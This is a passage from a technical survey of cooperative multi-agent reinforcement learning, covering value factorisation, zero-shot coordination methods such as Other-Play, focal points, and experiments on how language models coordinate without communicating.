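Q(a, b) = Q₁(a) + Q₂(b)

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what this form learns when the agents chose their actions independently in the training data. In a one-step game with two agents, each agent's value for an action is the average reward of that action over the partner's actions in the data, minus half the overall average reward. (A constant can also move from one agent's values to the other's without changing any choice.)

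Suppose the data come from random play of the climbing game, with all nine joint actions equally common. Each action's average reward is then the one calculated earlier for a random partner (for C, 1.67 for the first agent and 3.67 for the second), and the overall average is −3.44. The fitted team value of each joint action is the sum of its two actions' averages minus the overall average. These values are shown below, with the true rewards in brackets.

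| Additive fit | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | −9.2 (11) | −10.6 (−30) | 0.8 (0) |
| **Agent picks B** | −8.6 (−30) | −9.9 (7) | 1.4 (6) |
| **Agent picks C** | −1.2 (0) | −2.6 (0) | 8.8 (5) |

The agents choose C and earn 5. The best joint action, which has a reward of 11, has one of the lowest values in the table, even though it came up in training as often as any other.

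The formula subtracts the same amount from the value of each of an agent's actions, so it ranks them exactly as an independent learner would from the same data. Training the agents together in this way therefore doesn't change the 14% threshold for pressing in TIMING.

The agents' training data change as their choices change. In the experiment by Bhustali and colleagues, VDN's best runs reached a reward of 6 per step, with one agent choosing B and the other C. Exploration may explain why the second agent didn't also move to B, which would have raised the reward to 7. If its partner explores more than about 8% of the time, the occasional −30 outweighs the gain. Wang and colleagues proved that with little enough exploration, an additive learner has at least one stable solution that gives the best policy, but the agents have to get near that solution first.

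QMIX is more flexible. It combines the agents' values through a monotonic function, which never falls when one of those values rises. Such a function can represent any reward table in which each agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever its partner does. If TIMING had no penalty, pressing would never be worse than waiting, and QMIX could represent the game exactly. With the penalty, pressing is better when the partner presses and worse when the partner waits. No monotonic function can represent that reversal or the similar one in CHOICE.

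A monotonic form that can't represent a game's payoffs may still pick the right action. When both agents play TIMING at random, the closest monotonic fit values the joint press at 10 and everything else at −1.33, so both agents press. But when they play the climbing game at random, the closest fit values "both choose C" at 5 and "both choose A" at 4.25, so the agents choose C and get 5 again. In practice, QMIX reached the best payoff, 11, only in outlying runs.

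In their main experiments, Bhustali and colleagues had four agents each maintain one component of a system. Methods with separate agents cost on average only 0.3% more than a near-optimal central plan when the system needed all four components to work, but 10.3% more when it needed only one. A two-agent version with both components broken helps explain the difference. If the system needs both, repairing one alone wastes money, as a lone press does in TIMING, and the additive form correctly has both agents repair when failure is expensive. If either component is enough, only one agent should repair, but the additive form still has both repair. This problem is closer to CHOICE, since the agents must settle which of them acts.

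### Lifting the monotonic limit

Later methods try to let each agent choose its own action without the monotonic limit. Weighted QMIX, which solved the eight-predator game, keeps the monotonic form and changes only the weights used to fit it. QTRAN learns a separate team value and, according to *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), uses soft penalties to keep the agents' choices consistent with it. QPLEX adds a joint advantage, which measures how much worse a joint action is than the agents' current choice. ResQ adds a zero or negative correction to a monotonic function, so it can lower the value of bad combinations without lowering the value of the best one.

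Wang and colleagues proved that a learner able to represent every consistent team value converges to the best policy if its data cover all joint actions, each agent observes the full state, and every round of training finds the best possible fit.

Tao and colleagues studied what happens when training starts from a poor choice, and found problems with three of these methods. In some games, no setting of Weighted QMIX's weights makes the best joint action stable. QPLEX keeps the best joint action once it has found it, but it can also get stuck on worse ones. In ResQ, only the best joint action is stable, but it is only weakly stable, so the agents may find it and then lose it. Tao and colleagues' own method trains in several rounds, and treats every payoff no better than that of the previous round's choice as equally worthless. In the climbing game, once the agents have found the payoff of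 7, the penalties of −30 would count the same as a 5 or a 6, and only the 11 would count as better.

### When a joint table hasn't seen enough

Even an unrestricted joint table helps only if the agents use it well and have tried enough joint actions. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, tested both conditions in a game where two predators chase two prey, varying the animals' speed and stamina. The predators learned one table covering their 25 joint actions. In the standard version, each predator rated each of its own actions by averaging over its partner's possible actions, weighted equally. Predators using this rule took longer to capture prey than independent learners in nearly every comparison. In the climbing game, agents using the same rule would choose C even with a perfect table.

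In another version, called joint execution, both predators took the best joint action in the table. On a 5-by-5 grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the average capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7, a fall of 42% that held in all ten runs. In the other settings on that grid, it helped little or not at all. On an 8-by-8 grid, it made the predators 6% to 15% slower in every setting.

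Atif and Atif think the difference comes from how much of the table the predators had filled in. All values started at 0 and every step carried a penalty of 5, so a joint action the team had never tried usually had a higher value than one it had tried. On the small grid, the joint action with the highest value was untried in 14% to 27% of visits. On the large grid, it was untried in 80% to 94% of visits, so following the table mostly meant trying something new.

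Training would have to be far longer to help. The large grid has about 11.3 million states and 25 joint actions, which makes roughly 280 million entries, one for each combination of state and joint action. Training lasted 200,000 episodes of at most 200 steps, or up to 40 million steps, so the team couldn't have tried more than a sixth of the entries. This problem doesn't arise in TIMING, which has only four entries.

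The result is also weak evidence about synchronisation, because one predator could capture prey alone. Atif and Atif built a variant that needs two predators for each capture but didn't run it.

### Choosing the training sample centrally

A central program can also help by choosing which joint actions the agents try, while each agent still learns its own policy. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) uses this method to correct unlucky samples. In one example, two agents each earn 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose A earns 0 and the other earns 6. Against a random partner, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so both agents should learn A. But in four plays the agents might differ every time. Each would then see A earn 0 and B earn 6, and move towards B.

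The same accident can happen in TIMING. When both agents choose at random, there is a 32% chance that they never press together in four plays, in which case every press earns −2. With 16 plays, the chance falls to 1%.

The method, called CoSER, tracks the joint actions in the current sample and makes the under-represented ones more likely. Corrado and Hanna tested it on a 3-by-3 grid where the agents earn 0.9 if both reach one corner at the same time and lose 0.1 if only one does. They earn 0.1 if either reaches the opposite corner. CoSER raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over ordinary sampling. It added 19 points in a game where agents push a boulder together and 10 in one where they gather food together, with 100 training runs per method.

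The correction has to apply to the agents' joint actions. Success on the grid fell by 20 points when each agent balanced only its own actions. If two agents each alternate between A and B to keep their own counts even, one can choose A whenever the other chooses B, so they never choose A together.

CoSER doesn't cure relative overgeneralisation. If two agents in TIMING rarely press, pressing looks worse than waiting even in a perfectly representative sample. In some games, Corrado and Hanna rescaled the rewards so that the average update favoured cooperation from the start.

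### A common random signal

All these methods change training but leave the agents unconnected during play. Another option is to let both agents observe the same random signal. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two drivers at a junction. If each driver tosses a separate coin to decide whether to go, sometimes both go or neither does, so no pair of independent policies can make each driver go half the time while the other stops. If both see the same coin toss, one can go on heads and the other on tails. Chen, Guo and colleagues proved that agents with a suitable common signal can reproduce any joint policy available to a central controller.

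In CHOICE, a common signal doesn't raise the most that the agents can earn. Agents with separate policies can already earn 10 on every step by always taking different plates, so they gain nothing by using the signal to vary who takes which plate. Agents with identical policies and no labels still earn at most 5, because both receive the same signal and respond with the same probabilities. A common signal can correlate the agents' actions, but it can't distinguish the agents as the separate random numbers in Patil and colleagues' method do.

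Random joint choices are more useful against an opponent. Chen and colleagues tested teams of two in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that the team should avoid. Each agent chose one of two actions, and the pair determined the team's move. The best strategy mixes the three good moves equally, which independent agents can't do without sometimes producing the bad one. Teams with a common signal learned to use each good move about a third of the time. The training also rewarded the agents for making the signal recoverable from their behaviour, since they might otherwise have ignored it.

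In TIMING, a common signal may be most useful during exploration. Like the shared clock described earlier, it can make two waiting agents explore on the same 10% of steps, so that when one presses, the other also presses half the time. This raises the average reward for pressing from −1.4 to 4, while waiting averages about −0.05, so even independent learners would learn to press.

### Clocks, readiness messages and waiting steps

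A shared clock can help agents in TRAVEL time their arrival, but not detect whether the partner has been held up. Messages can provide that information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real ground vehicles. A simulation makes both agents act at the same instant, but real vehicles' clocks drift and their computation times differ. One vehicle therefore reports that it is ready before each action. The other acts as coordinator and broadcasts a signal to execute once both are ready.

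With Liu and colleagues' method, the average difference between the two vehicles' step counts in four navigation tasks was zero, compared with 5.6 to 11.5 steps for three other methods. Liu and colleagues also changed how the vehicles carried out their actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. The waiting made the tasks take longer.

These messages synchronize the agents' actions but don't influence which actions they choose. Two agents that had learned to wait in TIMING would still wait, just at the same time. If the message instead meant "I am ready to press", and neither agent pressed until both had sent it, neither would ever press alone and every press would earn 10. In CHOICE, such a message would help only if it also named a plate.

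*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds waiting into the agents' plans. A language model is given the whole situation and writes a list of actions for each agent, which can include waiting until a team-mate reaches a certain point or until something in the environment changes. In TRAVEL, each agent's plan could be to go to its plate and stay there until the other arrives. A separate program checks these conditions as the game runs. If two agents are each waiting for the other, much like the pair in TIMING, the program detects the loop and prompts the language model for a new plan.

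The system completed 96.1% of tasks in a standard two-player cooking game, compared with 91.3% for the best of the other language-model systems. When unexpected events disrupted the game on the same layout, the figures were 93.0% and 71.5%. On a ring-shaped layout with unexpected events, it completed 88.3%, but agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without written plans or waiting steps, completed 96.2%. You et al. tested their system without the component that detects when a plan is out of date, but their main tests never removed the waiting steps, so it isn't clear how much those steps contributed.

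## Does what a pair has learned work with a new partner?

Two agents that always succeed together in CHOICE may fail every time with an agent from another pair, because that pair may have settled on the opposite assignment of plates. This incompatibility would not show in either pair's training scores, because both pairs earn the maximum.

Researchers test for such failures by swapping partners between separately trained pairs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, call this cross-play. In self-play, agents keep the partners they trained with. If 100 pairs learned CHOICE and split evenly between the two assignments, they would average 10 in self-play and just under 5 in cross-play, about the same as random play.

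In TIMING, pairs that have learned to press can swap partners freely. But if a pressing pair swaps partners with a pair that is stuck waiting, each new pair earns −2, which is less than either pair earned before. In TRAVEL, the result depends on whether agents can stay on their plates. If one pair has learned to arrive on step 12 and another on step 14, a mixed pair succeeds on step 14 when the first agent can stay on its plate until the second arrives. Otherwise, the two agents miss each other.

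### The lever game

Hu and colleagues used cross-play to study zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must succeed at their first meeting without communicating. They asked which learning rule several independent teams should agree on if their agents will have to work together in games not yet known. The teams can agree on a general rule in advance, but not on how to play a particular game. An agent has no time to learn about its partner, but it can assume that the partner's designers were trying to solve the same problem.

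In Hu and colleagues' lever game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. In the first version, they earn 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers can only choose at random and earn 0.1 on average.

In the second version, one lever gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. An agent that tries for a reward of 1 must choose among nine levers without knowing which one its partner will pick, so it averages 1/9, or about 0.11. If both agents choose the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time. The slightly worse lever is the right choice because it is the only one of its kind, and it would still be the right choice if its reward were 0.2.

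Agents that train together (self-play) never learn to choose the 0.9 lever, because a pair earns more by settling on one of the levers that pay 1. Over 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, chose the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 both with their own partners and with agents from other runs.

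An agent that assumes its partner picks any of the ten levers at random will also choose wrongly, because a 1.0 lever then earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. Hu and colleagues tried training agents through successive levels of reasoning about a partner. In a larger game, the resulting agents did not work well with strangers. Hu and colleagues remark that this method would necessarily fail in the lever game too.

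### The symmetry argument

Other-Play finds the right lever in four steps:

1. List the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the actions, situations and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1.0 lever with the 0.9 lever is not.
2. Treat every relabelled version of a partner's policy as equally likely. A team whose agent learned to pull lever 3 could just as easily have ended up with one that pulls lever 7.
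3. Score each policy by its average reward with such a partner. "Pull lever 3" scores 1/9, because the partner may be on any of the nine 1.0 levers. "Pull the 0.9 lever" scores 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In symbols, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies (π₁, π₂) that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the expected total reward, φ is a symmetry drawn at random, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In larger games, the training program does this by showing each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. Hu and colleagues proved that if one team uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better with a different learning rule, provided that the labels themselves carry no information.

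Other-Play needs a complete list of symmetries before training starts, and Hu and colleagues leave discovering them to future work. Both teams also have to use the method. For example, an Other-Play agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play agent that pulls lever 3.

Other-Play cannot solve CHOICE in a single round. Swapping the plates is a symmetry, so a partner whose plates are randomly relabelled takes each one half the time, and every policy scores 5 on average. If the game also had a bell that gave a reward of 6 when both agents rang it, agents trained with Other-Play would ring the bell.

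Playing for longer does not remove the problem, because several policies can share the highest score. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows this with two levers and two rounds. If the agents choose different levers in the first round, both choose at random in the second. If they choose the same lever, they can both repeat it or both switch. Repeating and switching are equally good, but an agent that repeats will fail to coordinate with one that switches.

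In CHOICE, agents that redraw plates after a collision face the same ambiguity. After a success, they can keep their plates or swap them, and either habit works if both agents share it. If one keeps and the other swaps, every success is followed by a collision. In the long run they succeed on only a third of rounds, which is worse than choosing at random.

### Conventions in a card game

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players can give a limited number of hints about colour or number, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Hu and colleagues used permutations of the colours as the symmetries, because the colours are interchangeable. They trained 12 agents with each method, starting from an existing learner called SAD.

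| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain SAD agents had learned private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed many of these codes while barely lowering self-play scores. But the extra task of predicting whether a card was playable helped even more on its own. Symmetric colours therefore cannot be the only source of incompatible conventions.

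Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues call the result preliminary, but it suggests conventions that work between separately trained agents are also easier for people to follow.

### Training for a partner who may deviate

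A newer method needs no list of symmetries. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train each agent with an adversary that takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward. The adversary pays a penalty for departing from what the real partner does, so the agent prepares for plausible deviations and not for every conceivable one. In a one-step game, the agent values an action at

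−(1/τ) ln E[e^(−τu)]

where u is its payoff, E averages over the partner's actions, and τ sets how strongly it avoids risk. This is the risk-seeking formula for optimism with the sign reversed.

Risk aversion therefore makes TIMING harder to learn. With τ = 0.5, an agent prefers pressing only if its partner presses more than 39% of the time, compared with 14% for an agent that averages its rewards. Two agents that begin by acting at random would still start above the threshold, but a smaller shift towards waiting would take them below it.

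Qu and colleagues studied a different failure, in which one agent leaves the work to its partner. In their games, agents share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort, so one may learn to let the other do the work. This division of work is a convention, like who takes which plate. A pair that follows it can score well in training, but when two agents that both rely on their partners meet, neither does the work.

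In a simple cooking game, agents earned a shared reward for putting onions in a pot and paid a private cost for moving. Ordinary independent learners settled on free-riding in all 30 training runs, and their scores fell sharply with new partners. Risk-averse agents both contributed, and their scores hardly changed with new partners. In a chasing game, risk-averse agents scored slightly lower than ordinary learners in training, but their scores fell much less with new partners.

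The method also helped pairs of language models that debated school mathematics problems. Across six pairings of models of different sizes, it raised the share of problems that both answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

Risk aversion works in the cooking game because an agent that may have to manage alone learns to do the work itself. An agent in CHOICE cannot do this because it cannot cover both plates. If a stranger is equally likely to take either plate, the two are equally risky, so risk aversion does not favor either one.

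Coordinating with a new partner is even harder when the agents prefer different outcomes. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, trained agents on a repeated game with two good outcomes, one with rewards of 4 and 1 and the other with rewards of 2 and 2. In one experiment, the two players averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners, but 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other training runs. Agents that share a reward can safely accept whichever outcome their partner prefers, but in this game a partner could exploit an agent that always did so.

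### Focal points

People often coordinate with strangers by choosing something that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In the 1950s, Schelling sent people a questionnaire asking where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. As Schelling recalled in Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), many of the respondents were students at Yale, and a large share chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station.

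The choice depended on their shared background. Most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, couples often met in New York, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Schelling said later students almost never gave that answer.

The idea came from a road trip on which Schelling and two friends lost each other in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon thinking separately about where to meet if it happened again, and all three chose the main post office. They had looked for a place that anyone could find and that every city has exactly one of, which left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. They chose the post office because they were already collecting their mail at post offices along the way. Looking for a unique place resembles the search for a unique lever, but choosing among the three depended on shared experience, which zero-shot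 coordination deliberately excludes.

People also pick the odd one out when only the payoffs differ. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which two people had to choose the same option from four, three paying 10 and one paying 9. The most common choice was the option paying 9.

Bardsley and Ule wanted to know whether people coordinate by predicting their partner or by team reasoning, which means asking "What should we do?" and then doing their own part. In their game, two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each wins that amount, and if they differ, each loses the larger number. The best replies to a partner who chooses at random are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average, while 10 loses 8. A team reasoner would choose 10, because matching on 10 pays the most.

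The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning rather than the best reply to a random partner, although some choices fitted neither. A focal point can therefore help two people coordinate even if neither starts by predicting what the other will do.

### Language models that cannot communicate

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share focal points with each other and with people. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 16 models and 301 people in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They asked 12 open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world". One group only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a reward for matching another participant, and a third for differing. Each model answered each question 50 times under each condition. The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer.

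| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models were much better than people at matching but worse at differing. Two copies of a model succeeded in giving different answers 73% of the time, compared with 96% for people. CHOICE would be harder than these questions because it has only two answers. Two agents choosing at random will pick different months 92% of the time, but different plates only half the time.

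Much of the matching comes from shared training rather than prediction. Two copies of a model agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to. Two copies of Gemma3-27B gave the same answer 92% or 93% of the time in all three conditions. The model did not adjust to the task, yet it was the best at matching and the worst at differing.

The reward for matching still changed what most models chose. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers without an incentive and 79% with one. The overall rise in agreement from 58% to 72% probably understates the effect, because only the models with an incentive were told to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the condition without an incentive and repeated it with 14 of the models, agreement fell to 45%. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned what another player would probably choose or, without predicting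 the partner's choice, which answer was uniquely obvious.

The models were less successful at using such reasoning to give different answers. They often wrote that they should pick something obscure, but two copies of a model still gave the same answer far more often than two people did. Telling a model that it was playing with an identical copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points. When the models were prompted to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%.

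In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 models two sets of multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people. When the task was to match answers, the models were competitive with people on one set but clearly worse on the other, where the best answer often depended on culture. Asking them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their results to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option listed, even though the order was shuffled. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less, which again points to shared training.

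### When no answer stands out

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses nine small games, including Cat & Dog, in which any signal is arbitrary. Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, but the pair then gains 5 instead of 10. She can also turn a light on or off without reducing the reward, but they have not agreed what the light means. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

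If Bob is going to guess, using the light is better than removing the wall only when the two agents agree on what the light means more than 75% of the time. Two strangers who each chose a code arbitrarily would agree half the time and score 0 on average. Yet pairs of different models often used the light, and they scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently better but still chose "on" for cat, reasoning that this was the usual meaning. GPT-5.2 called it natural for "on" to mean dog.

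Telling the models that their partner was a copy made them do worse, even though playing with a copy should make a shared code easier to find. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it wasn't told this, and about 5% of the time when it was. In the rest of the games with a supposed copy, it turned the light on for either animal, which gave Bob no information. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Two small models removed the wall almost every time, while several much larger ones rarely did.

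These failures suggest that the models' success at naming the same city or number is weak evidence that they can predict a partner. They match well when their training has given them the same obvious answer, but otherwise they often choose as if the partner shared their preference.

Labels can also create competing focal points. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a big red arrow marked a different lever. When Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play for both agents, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever marked by the arrow in all six runs. Either choice works with a partner that follows the same cue, but not with one that follows the other.

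To remedy this, Hayler and colleagues give all the models the same short set of written principles, much as designers might agree to use Other-Play. Under these principles, the models should avoid any signal or division of roles that they could replace with an equally good alternative. Models playing Cat & Dog with the principles consistently removed the wall and earned 5. Across the nine games, the principles lowered the failure rate of GPT-5.2 in five and of Grok 4.1 Fast in six. But they also made the models too cautious in games that gave them time to establish a convention. The models kept taking the safe option when they could have tried a signal, seen how the partner responded, and used it from then on.
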